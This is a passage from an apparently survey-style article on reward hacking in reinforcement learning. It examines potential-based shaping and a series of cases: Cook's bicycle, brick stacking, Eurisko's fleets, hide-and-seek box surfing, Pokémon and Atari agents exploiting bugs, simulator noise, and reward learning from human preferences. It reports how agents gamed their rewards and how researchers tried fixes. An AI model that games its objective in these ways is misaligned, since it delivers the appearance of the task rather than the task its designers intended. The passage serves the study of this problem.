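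The same cancellation happens on any path. Over *n* steps, from state *s*₀ to state *s*ₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(*s*₁) in the second, γ²Φ(*s*₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer. The remaining term, −Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the agent started.

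If a ride can end, its final state must have a potential of zero, whether the bicycle has arrived or fallen. Any ride that starts 1,000 metres from the goal then collects a discounted total of exactly 1,000 shaping points, however it ends. A bicycle that falls 50 metres from the goal receives 50 points on its last step, which looks like a reward for crashing, but the crash doesn't increase its total.

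The best policy therefore stays the same. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows some policy. Shaping changes this to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. The argument works for any policy, so the shaped reward ranks all policies just as the original one did. Skalse and colleagues call a score that meets this strict condition unhackable with respect to the reward it stands for.

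*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy score best. Many shaping rewards that aren't potential-based still work well in the task they were written for, but their designers have no general guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

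### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee for potential-based shaping holds only relative to the original reward. If the original reward favors the wrong behavior, the shaped reward will too. A potential-based bonus for moving would not have changed the ranking of Sims's toppling towers. Shaping also doesn't correct for simulator bugs, so a creature that gets its speed from a physics error still receives the original reward.

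The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards lead to the same updates as no shaping if the unshaped learner's initial estimates of *Q* include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are valuable, and its accuracy affects how quickly the agent learns. If a wall stands between the bicycle and the goal, a potential based on distance favours riding towards the wall, and training may end before the agent discovers the detour.

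Potential-based shaping keeps the extra reward from leading the agent away from a sound task reward, but it doesn't help the many designers who don't have a sound task reward.

### Uprightness, speed and a straight line

Cook's own bicycle controller, for example, used the simulator to choose each action, which avoided the thousands of practice rides. At every instant, the program simulated pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right, and leaving them alone, each followed by no further steering until the bicycle crashed. It then took the action with the best result by whatever criterion Cook had chosen. In reinforcement learning terms, this is one round of improvement on a policy of never steering.

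Cook first rewarded staying upright. Instead of riding normally, the simulated bicycle balanced at almost zero speed and did stunts with its front wheel, such as spinning the handlebars in full circles. It could do this because it had no cables to twist and its handlebars couldn't hit the frame.

To discourage the stunts, Cook rewarded speed. The bicycle then swooped from side to side, because each swoop briefly made it go faster. Cook next rewarded going in a straight line. The bicycle went very straight and fell over at once, because staying upright requires steering slightly off the line to correct each lean.

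Each of the two fixes was followed by a new exploit, but that doesn't show that every further fix would have failed. Each new criterion seems to have replaced the previous one, in which case the third did not reward staying upright. The method also judged each action as if nobody would steer afterwards, so it gave no credit for keeping the bicycle in a position from which later steering could save it. A learner that took its own later actions into account might have kept the bicycle upright in order to go straight for longer.

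Cook saw that a weighted combination might work, but said the question would then become how long people will take to program the controller rather than how long the controller will take to learn. Random gusts of simulated wind did not significantly change the results.

Cook gave up on repairing the reward and stopped using rewards altogether. Cook instead asked people who had practised on the virtual bicycle how they rode it, and they said they concentrated on the angle of lean. Cook turned this into a controller with two artificial neurons. One sets a lean to suit the desired direction, and the other pushes the handlebars to produce that lean. The controller worked almost immediately and could follow a series of points on the ground.

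### Stacking two bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. The basic reward was sound, giving 1 for every step in which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm practically never stacks two bricks by chance, so the team tried adding rewards for intermediate stages. They trained ten agents with each version of the reward.

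| Rewards per step | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | Nothing useful |
| Also 0.25 for grasping the first brick | Grasping, but very slowly |
| Also 0.125 for having the fingers close to it | Grasping much sooner, but no stacking |
| Also smoothly rising rewards for approaching the brick and then the stacking position | The full task |

While designing these components, the team ran into several exploits. In one, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the team had measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Krakovna and colleagues retell this case in their story of the red and blue bricks. The published reward gives the grasping points only when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the team says is possible only if the arm is holding it.

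Another agent held on to its brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. With the published numbers, stacking would soon have earned more. Suppose the agent gets no reward for 10 steps after letting go, and then earns 1 point a step for the stacked bricks. Holding on earns 0.25 a step, so stacking is ahead after 14 steps, or less than a second. Either the earlier numbers were different or the agent was stuck in a local optimum, where a clumsy release loses the grasping reward without earning the stacking reward. In a third failure, which was less of an exploit, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was useless for stacking.

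The final reward is not potential-based, since it gives points for every step in which the arm holds the brick. A potential-based reward would give points once for the grasp and take them back if the arm dropped the brick. Large increases from one stage to the next protect the composite reward from exploitation. Even an agent that held its brick next to the stacking position for all 150 steps would earn at most 75 points, while the agents that stacked reliably averaged over 100. A designer can check an inequality like this on paper, but only for the behaviours they think of.

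The trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. The success rate was 98.2% when the first brick was already in the gripper, and 99.2% when the policies only had to grasp. The paper doesn't report which reward produced these policies, or how often and in what order the team revised the components. This case therefore counts as one that reached the intended behaviour after an unknown number of fixes, and the three failures may not have occurred one after another.

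Popov and colleagues also found a way to train agents without shaping, which left no grasping reward to exploit. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an agent they had already trained, so the learner often began close to stacking the bricks. With these starts and only the basic reward, all ten agents learned the task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. The drawback is that a person or an earlier agent must already be able to do the task.

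*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* later used curriculum learning, in which an agent moves from easier exercises to harder ones, to produce controllers that could follow slaloms, lane changes and full circles. Following these paths is a much stricter test of steering than the 1998 test, though newer learning algorithms and faster computers presumably also contributed to the improvement.

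### Robots that drive backwards

Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for users of a robot simulator, is one of the few later publications that describe both a redesigned shaping reward and what the agent did with it. Its robots are small wheeled vehicles called Jetbots that should drive in a commanded direction. The redesigned reward multiplies the robot's forward speed, which is negative when it reverses, by its alignment, which is negative when it faces away from the commanded direction. A robot driving forwards at speed 1 in the right direction earns 1 × 1 = 1. A robot facing the opposite way and reversing at the same speed also earns (−1) × (−1) = 1, without having to turn round.

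The robots trained faster with the new reward, and they learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. The tutorial says this may be desirable. If it isn't, the designer can replace the alignment with a quantity that is never negative, such as its exponential, so that reversing always lowers the reward. The case is weak evidence about repairs, because the tutorial presents the gain from the redesign as faster training, not the end of an exploit. But it shows how a seemingly harmless change can reward an unplanned behaviour as much as the planned one.

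*Specification Gaming Examples* lists two more robots that learned to move backwards. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. A line-following robot, rewarded for staying on its track, reversed along a straight stretch by alternately turning left and right instead of following the track round a bend. Its only actions were turning left, turning right and moving forward, so its designer may well have thought it could not reverse. The list gives no retraining results for either robot.

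The most recent evidence is from 2026, when unnatural gaits scored well on HumanoidBench. The benchmark used stock rewards that had not just been repaired, so this result doesn't show how often a repaired reward fails again. To find that out, researchers would have to correct the rewards, train new agents on them and judge the gaits again.

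## Game rules, game engines and game-playing agents

Researchers usually work with games that someone else wrote, including the rules, scoring and bugs. They can change the reward they give an agent, and sometimes the rules, but they often can't fix the game itself. In multiplayer games, opponents also learn to block each other's exploits, which can look like a fix even though nobody has changed anything.

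### Eurisko's fleets

In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, based on the science-fiction game Traveller, players spent an imaginary trillion credits on warships and then fought each other's fleets. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, designed his fleet with Eurisko, a heuristic discovery program that used rules of thumb to produce new designs and could also revise those rules. Eurisko was not an evolutionary algorithm in the strict sense, but it compared its designs in simulated battles, so it treated a design that won through a gap in the game's rules like any other winner.

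*Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a web page reproducing a passage by Eric Drexler, recounts that the other contestants at the 1981 national tournament laughed at Lenat's fleet and then lost to it in every round. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing on a gaming forum, shows 96 ships, 75 of which belong to one class with an asteroid for a hull, heavy armour and missiles. Those 75 ships cost about 13 billion credits each and used nearly 98% of the budget. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a winning fleet of stationary and defenceless ships, which doesn't match this listing.

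In the draft *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, tournament organiser Housman (1982) explained why such "rocks" did well. Missiles cost nothing and weighed nothing, so ships never ran out of them, and some battles passed 400 turns without a result. A hit on a ship's only battery of a given weapon weakened the battery without destroying it, so designers bought single batteries of many weapons just to absorb damage. Housman proposed rationing missiles, letting one hit destroy a small battery, giving attackers a slight chance against even the toughest armour, and letting players abandon damaged ships.

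In the usual account, the organisers changed the rules for 1982 and Eurisko produced a different winning fleet, which destroyed its own crippled ships so they wouldn't slow the rest. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if Lenat won again, and he stopped entering. If Housman's rule on abandoning ships was in force by the 1982 tournament, that fix may have helped create the second exploit. But his text was only a draft, and he had tried the changes only in consolation rounds.

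Much of this story rests on Lenat's own account. Drexler quotes him, and the published description of the 1981 fleet is his. Housman independently confirms that armoured rocks with missiles won in 1981, though he never mentions Lenat or Eurisko. The second win is harder to check. Pete, a Traveller forum contributor who tried to reconstruct the tournaments, knew where the 1981 fleet had appeared in print but had to ask whether anyone had recorded the 1982 one. On the same forum, Spinward Flow and others compare slow, heavily armoured ships in 1981 with fast, unarmoured ones in 1982. The published rules already scheduled a higher technology level for the second year, so players would have had reason to redesign their fleets anyway.

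Lenat also took part in the search, discarding poor ideas between runs and encouraging promising ones. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first win. The case counts as a successive exploit followed by abandonment, though the evidence for everything after 1981 is thin. Lenat wanted to win and did, so the outcome was a problem only for the organisers, who had wanted a different kind of contest.

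### Hide-and-seek

At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all hidden and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. For the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

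The researchers also took 10 points from any agent for each step it spent too far outside an 18-metre square. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes OpenAI's explanation that, without a penalty for leaving, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Hiders earn 2 points more per step for staying hidden than for being seen, so the penalty makes running away a losing strategy.

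This penalty was a fix, but the agents produced the changes in the next table without any change to the rules. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues.

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
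| 100 million | Seekers climb in over ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Box surfing was possible because an agent could move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. If it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. They list surfing among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment.

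When the hiders locked the boxes, seekers could still surf in any game where the hiders missed one. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Letting agents push themselves only while standing on the ground would have stopped surfing in every game. The researchers left the rule as it was, whereas the developers of NERO removed the bug that let robots walk over walls.

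With the penalty, the agents hid and sought inside the area, as the researchers had intended. Surfing then appeared in the same runs, so it counts as a successive exploit, but it was probably unrelated to the penalty. The seekers took much longer to discover surfing than to discover how to use ramps. It is unclear whether the researchers added the penalty after seeing the endless running, or removed it later to see what would happen.

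In another exploit described in OpenAI's captions, hiders used the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area. A simpler version of the environment also penalised agents for taking objects outside, and there the hiders dragged the ramp into their room and blocked the doors. A successful fix would be expected to produce this behaviour, but Baker and colleagues don't present the extra penalty as a response to the ramp exploit.

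The researchers varied a penalty in another game, where hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, so they penalised them for going near the walls after the preparation period. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes. This strategy emerged after about 70 billion steps of experience, compared with half as many without the penalty and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout the game. In that last version, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away. The strategy still earned reward under every version of the penalty because none of them stopped hiders from moving the seekers.

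### Whidden's Pokémon agent

In the video game Pokémon Red, players explore a large map, catch creatures called Pokémon, and train them to defeat gym leaders. Peter Whidden's video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training an agent with a succession of rewards. Whidden first rewarded the agent for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. It lingered in its home town, where moving water and wandering characters kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden then required a larger difference before counting a screen as new, and the agent began to explore.

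The agent still had little reason to fight, so Whidden added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in its party. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that this kept the agent fighting and catching Pokémon, but also led it to avoid Pokémon Centers, where players heal their party. The Centers contain a computer for storing Pokémon, and when the agent accidentally stored a few, its total level dropped sharply and it lost a large amount of reward. In HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*, Whidden says that a single such loss kept the agent away in all later games.

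The level reward worked like the potential in potential-based shaping. The agent lost reward when it stored a Pokémon and would have regained the same amount by taking it out again, so in principle a visit to the computer needn't have reduced its total reward by much. But the agent never learned to take the Pokémon out again, and avoiding the building was easier to learn.

Whidden changed the reward again so that only increases in the total counted, and the agent began to use the Pokémon Centers. But rewarding every increase would let an agent earn points repeatedly by storing and retrieving the same Pokémon. Rewarding the agent only when the total exceeds its previous maximum prevents this.

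A penalty for losing battles also misfired. The agent stopped pressing the button that advanced the game after a defeat, which postponed the penalty indefinitely. This was an exploit, whereas avoiding the Centers was closer to a harmful side effect.

The agent eventually explored, fought, healed its party and beat Brock, the first gym leader. According to GamesRadar, that took 7,000 hours of play, and after 50,000 hours the agent still hadn't found the second gym. The case counts as reaching the intended behaviour for the tasks Whidden's changes addressed, but not for the whole game. Whidden watched the agent and corrected one problem at a time, so nobody knows which earlier changes the final agent still needed.

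### Removing the healing reward

Whidden also worked on a more systematic test. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents with and without particular rewards, five times for each version. The agents earned 2 points for each completed event, such as a battle against a trainer, and 0.005 for each new place on the map. They also earned points for raising their party's level and for regaining health. A full recovery by one Pokémon was worth 2.5 points, more than a completed event.

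The healing reward was supposed to encourage sensible preparation, but it had no penalty for losing health. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur exploited this in the cave of Mt. Moon. Bulbasaur and the cave's wild Zubats have similar moves that drain health from an opponent, so they could drain each other for a very long time, and the agent earned reward whenever Bulbasaur regained health. These agents healed 399 times per game on average, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle. None of the Bulbasaur agents reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave.

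When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, the Bulbasaur agents healed about nine times per game, and 26% reached the city. The other agents' results were mixed. In the table, Misty is the leader of the second gym, and "fast" means the researchers sped up the text and turned off battle animations.

| Agent | Reached Cerulean City, with healing reward | Without it | Beat Misty, with healing reward | Without it |
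|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 85% | 91% | 27% | 7% |
| Squirtle, fast | 93% | 73% | 33% | 12% |
| Charmander | 53% | 88% | 2% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent chooses | 75% | 45% | 29% | 1% |

Three of the five kinds of agent reached the city more often without the reward, and the gain was largest for those with Charmander and Bulbasaur. But every agent that had ever beaten Misty did so less often without the reward. The agents also almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the game sends the player back to the last Center visited, or home if the player hasn't visited one. This happened to the agents eight to ten times per game, and they then had to walk from their home town.

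Results varied widely between runs, so with five runs per version some of the differences may be due to chance. This is still unusually direct evidence about a repair, because the researchers compared the same system with and without the flawed reward. The healing loop disappeared and no new exploit of comparable size replaced it, but the agents also lost a useful habit they had learned from the reward. The researchers didn't test a potential-based version, which penalizes lost health and might have stopped the loop without removing all encouragement to heal.

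The agents' behavior was just as sensitive to the reward for visiting new places. Without it, agents barely left their starting point, visiting an average of 35 locations. When the researchers multiplied it by ten, only 4% of agents beat Brock. An event had been worth as much as 400 new places but was now worth only 40, so the agents avoided battles and menus to keep walking. By contrast, removing the level reward slightly raised the average number of milestones reached, from 4.19 to 4.60 out of 7, and barely changed the final level of the agents' strongest Pokémon.

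The discount rate caused a further problem. Squirtle is much better than Charmander against Brock, but agents that could choose their first Pokémon consistently took Charmander because reaching Squirtle took one more step. With γ at 0.997, a 2-point reward loses 0.006 points if it arrives one step later. The 2 points for beating Brock about 3,000 steps later were worth only 0.0002 when the agent chose. Taking Charmander could therefore give a higher discounted reward even if only Squirtle would beat Brock.

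Pleines and colleagues warn that refining the reward further risks creating new weaknesses. The next obstacle is a tree that the player must learn to cut down, and they expect an agent to need another reward for this because it takes a series of unrelated actions. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, report that agents in this game still often get stuck repeating actions or opening menus. Their system adds several mechanisms to counter such loops and targets only the opening tasks, up to the first battle with a rival.

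### The treasure room

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player searches dangerous rooms for keys and treasure. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player has a short time to collect gems worth 1,000 points each before the game moves on. A particular sequence of actions triggers a bug that keeps the player in the room while new gems continue to appear.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that found this bug. The algorithm stores game states it has reached, returns to a promising one and tries random actions from there. In a second phase, a neural network learns to play reliably, starting from the best recorded runs. The first phase completed level 1 in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring recording used the bug.

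The researchers discarded every recording that triggered the bug before choosing examples for the network, and did not change the game itself. The resulting networks completed level 1 in 99.8% of tests and scored 43,763 points on average, compared with 34,900 for a human expert. The second phase still rewarded points, so a network could in principle have rediscovered the bug, but the unlimited gems from the bug would probably have produced much higher scores. This case counts as reaching the intended behaviour after one fix.

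Another version of Go-Explore used information about the player's position, room and level, and explored more often from states in the highest level reached so far. It spent less time exploiting the treasure-room bug, although the gems were still worth the same number of points. Its trained networks averaged 666,474 points, mostly by completing many levels. Changing the search can therefore make an exploit less common without changing the game or its scoring.

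A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), dealt with two more faults. When the score passed a million, it rolled over, and the software that ran the game treated this as a loss of a million points. The researchers patched this bug, which was an obstacle to good play rather than an exploit, and Go-Explore went on to beat the human record of 1.2 million.

The second bug prevented a player on its last life from leaving the treasure room for the next level. One version of Go-Explore often arrived there on its last life, because it had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. Losing a life did not lower its score. The researchers ended each game at the first death, which avoided the bug and made sacrificing lives useless.

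*Specification Gaming Examples* lists another possible bug in this game. An agent trained by Tim Salimans and Richard Chen in 2018 learned to make a key reappear. The reappearance may be intentional, but either way a filter written for the treasure room would not catch it.

### Q*bert and CoastRunners

Two of the best-known exploits in games have no reported fix. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks on Atari games. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. One network finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The cubes began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on to the next level.

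The network could trigger the bug only under some starting conditions. It scored low in 22 of 30 tests and averaged 263,242, about what eight scores near a million would produce. The best networks from two other runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The researchers didn't know what caused the bug. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the behaviour didn't look right, but he didn't know the code of the version the researchers had used.

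Another Q*bert network jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the network kept repeating this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had deliberately let games continue after a death so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending the game at the first death, as the Go-Explore team did, would have stopped this loop but not necessarily the blinking cubes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented both behaviours as interesting solutions and reported no attempt to remove either.

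In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent that drove in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. Rewarding each target only once would have removed the reason to circle, but it might also have left the agent with too little reward to learn the rest of the course. Amodei and Clark did not report retraining the agent, so the effect of this change is unknown. One remedy they suggested was to learn the reward from human feedback, and other researchers later trained Atari agents on learned rewards.

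## Added noise and continually updated reward models

Most fixes so far removed one known exploit, but two other methods can work against exploits nobody has noticed yet. Researchers can add random noise to a simulator so tricks that depend on exact conditions stop scoring well, or they can keep correcting the reward while the agent trains. Several teams have also run the same system with and without these methods, a comparison missing from most of the other cases.

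### Too little, matched and too much noise

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the real robot, including how much its sensor readings and movements varied. They then evolved small neural networks to control the simulated robot and loaded them onto the real one. One task was to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders, and the other was to drive to a desk lamp.

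The team evolved controllers with no noise, with noise that matched the measurements, and with twice that much noise. They did five runs for each task at each noise level, 30 in all. They scored every controller out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation, and again for how closely the real robot reproduced that behaviour. The table gives the average scores.

| Simulator noise | Avoiding obstacles: behaviour | Avoiding obstacles: match with reality | Seeking light: behaviour | Seeking light: match with reality |
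|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Matched | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Matched noise scored best on every measure. However, the researchers assigned the scores subjectively, and with five runs per noise level, one unusual controller can noticeably shift an average.

One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated room indefinitely by always turning exactly 90 degrees. Its network was blind on one side, which caused no collisions as long as every turn was perfect. The real Khepera robot never responds exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it eventually hit objects.

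One controller evolved with doubled noise had the opposite problem, because it relied on noise to work. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were lit too weakly for the network to register them at once. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together and drove the robot forwards. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The researchers gave this controller 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for its match with reality. The other nine controllers evolved with doubled noise were merely less responsive or less jittery on the real robot.

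Noise also affected which controllers survived selection. Each network had only two 20-second trials. Without noise, evolution tended to produce strategies that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With too much noise, the same network could get very different scores in two identical tests, so a high score was partly luck. Jakobi and colleagues had thought that extra noise might mask the simulator's errors, but they called their evidence for this inconclusive.

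Noise can only disrupt an exploit that is sensitive to whatever the researchers vary. Varying gravity didn't stop the pogo stick in *Genetic Robots*, and gusts of wind made little difference to Cook's bicycle.

### An agent trained in a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used noise to counter errors in a simulator that was learned rather than programmed. In the game, a scenario from the shooter Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. An agent scores one point for each time step it survives, for up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent's average score over 100 games is above 750.

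The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player was about to die, from the previous numbers and the player's action. Together, the two networks could stand in for the game. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to train a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside this learned copy.

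In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games and made fireballs vanish as they began to form, but these moves don't work in Doom itself. The prediction network had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations that random play rarely reaches. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which made the network's errors easier to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to seeing the memory of a game engine.

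Their remedy was a setting called temperature, written τ. The network gives probabilities for several possible next pictures, and the program picks one at random. In the usual method, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. It also widens the random variation around each outcome as τ rises. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing and a 90% chance of staying put. At τ = 1 the chance of firing stays at 10%. At τ = 1.3 it rises to about 16%, at τ = 0.5 it falls to about 1%, and at τ = 0.1 it is about 3 in 10 billion.

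Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
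| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers got nearly perfect scores in the learned game but did slightly worse than random actions in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10 they hardly needed an exploit, because the monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did. At 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the learned game, which was now harder. At 1.30 the real score fell back almost to the pass mark. The learned game was now so unpredictable that an agent could die through bad luck, which made it hard to learn anything. The resulting controller was more cautious, with a lower but steadier score.

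Most of the improvement came before τ reached 1, where the copy is as random as the network's own predictions. Raising τ from 0.5 to 1 increased the real score by 672 points, and raising it further to 1.15 added 224. The standard deviations describe variation between games, not between training runs, so the best τ might differ slightly in a repeat of the experiment. The agent passed the test in the real game, so the case counts as reaching the intended behaviour.

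### Randomised simulators since then

Robotics researchers now routinely vary a simulator's mass, friction, motor strength and delays during training, a method called domain randomisation. More variation helps only up to a point. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of variation for a walking humanoid. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with a medium one and 0.27 with a wide one. Errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed.

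A policy that must cope with very different robots tends to choose actions that are safe on all of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy can be overcautious even on an ordinary robot. According to *Physical AI* (2026), ranges of variation that are too broad can produce this caution without fixing the failures seen in actual use. One way to choose a range is to start with a narrow one and widen it automatically whenever the policy performs well enough.

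The range also has to cover real conditions. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes how a policy trained with too much simulated friction learns to rely on grip that the real robot doesn't have. Randomising within the wrong range doesn't prevent this, and the result resembles the Khepera controller that relied on extra noise.

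Researchers can also choose what to vary after seeing a specific failure. The humanoid robots in *HuMBLE* (2026) learned to walk with stiff ankles, which was harmless in simulation but made them stumble in reality when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The team added rough ground to the simulator so that training covered many more ankle angles and impacts. The robots still started training on flat ground, because they also had to imitate the style of human movement.

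Randomisation sometimes makes little difference. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with and without it performed about equally well in simulation, and that varying the motors' response had no clear benefit on the real bicycle. Varying the bicycle's motion at the start of each run was more useful, because it helped agents discover stable riding almost immediately.

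Learned simulators have a more basic limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues had shown that useful unhackable rewards exist, though the new paper says their result needs one small extra condition. Those conditions don't guarantee that an unexploitable imperfect model exists. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan if any such ranking errors are to stay small.

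*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans only a few steps ahead in a learned model and makes a new plan at every step. When the agent had to swing up a jointed pendulum, the model's predicted rewards were close to the actual ones. The researchers attributed this partly to the short planning horizon, but they compared predicted and actual rewards on only this task.

Another approach is to keep correcting the model. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested that for harder tasks, researchers should let the trained agent play the real game, add those recordings to the data, retrain the model and repeat, though they hadn't needed to do this themselves. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training system that works this way because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it has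 changed.

### A reward learned from comparisons

Researchers can update a reward in much the same way if they learn it from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each moment a reward that would account for the choices. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

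*P* = e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives about 73%. When a person's choice contradicts the prediction, training adjusts the rewards to make that choice more likely. The agent learns from the predicted rewards without access to the real score.

The agent trained on the current reward model while people compared clips of its latest behaviour and the model learned from their answers. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. It also worked for goals that are hard to express as a formula. For example, after 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time.

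### What happened when feedback stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program made the comparisons using the task's real score, so human error played no part. The agents did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The clips had come from agents that had barely begun training, and a reward model trained on them captured only part of what matters in Pong.

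Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested reward models that had already received all their feedback. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, using recordings of a human expert and up to 6,800 comparisons, or labels, spread over 50 million steps. In most experiments a program again chose the labels based on the real score. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

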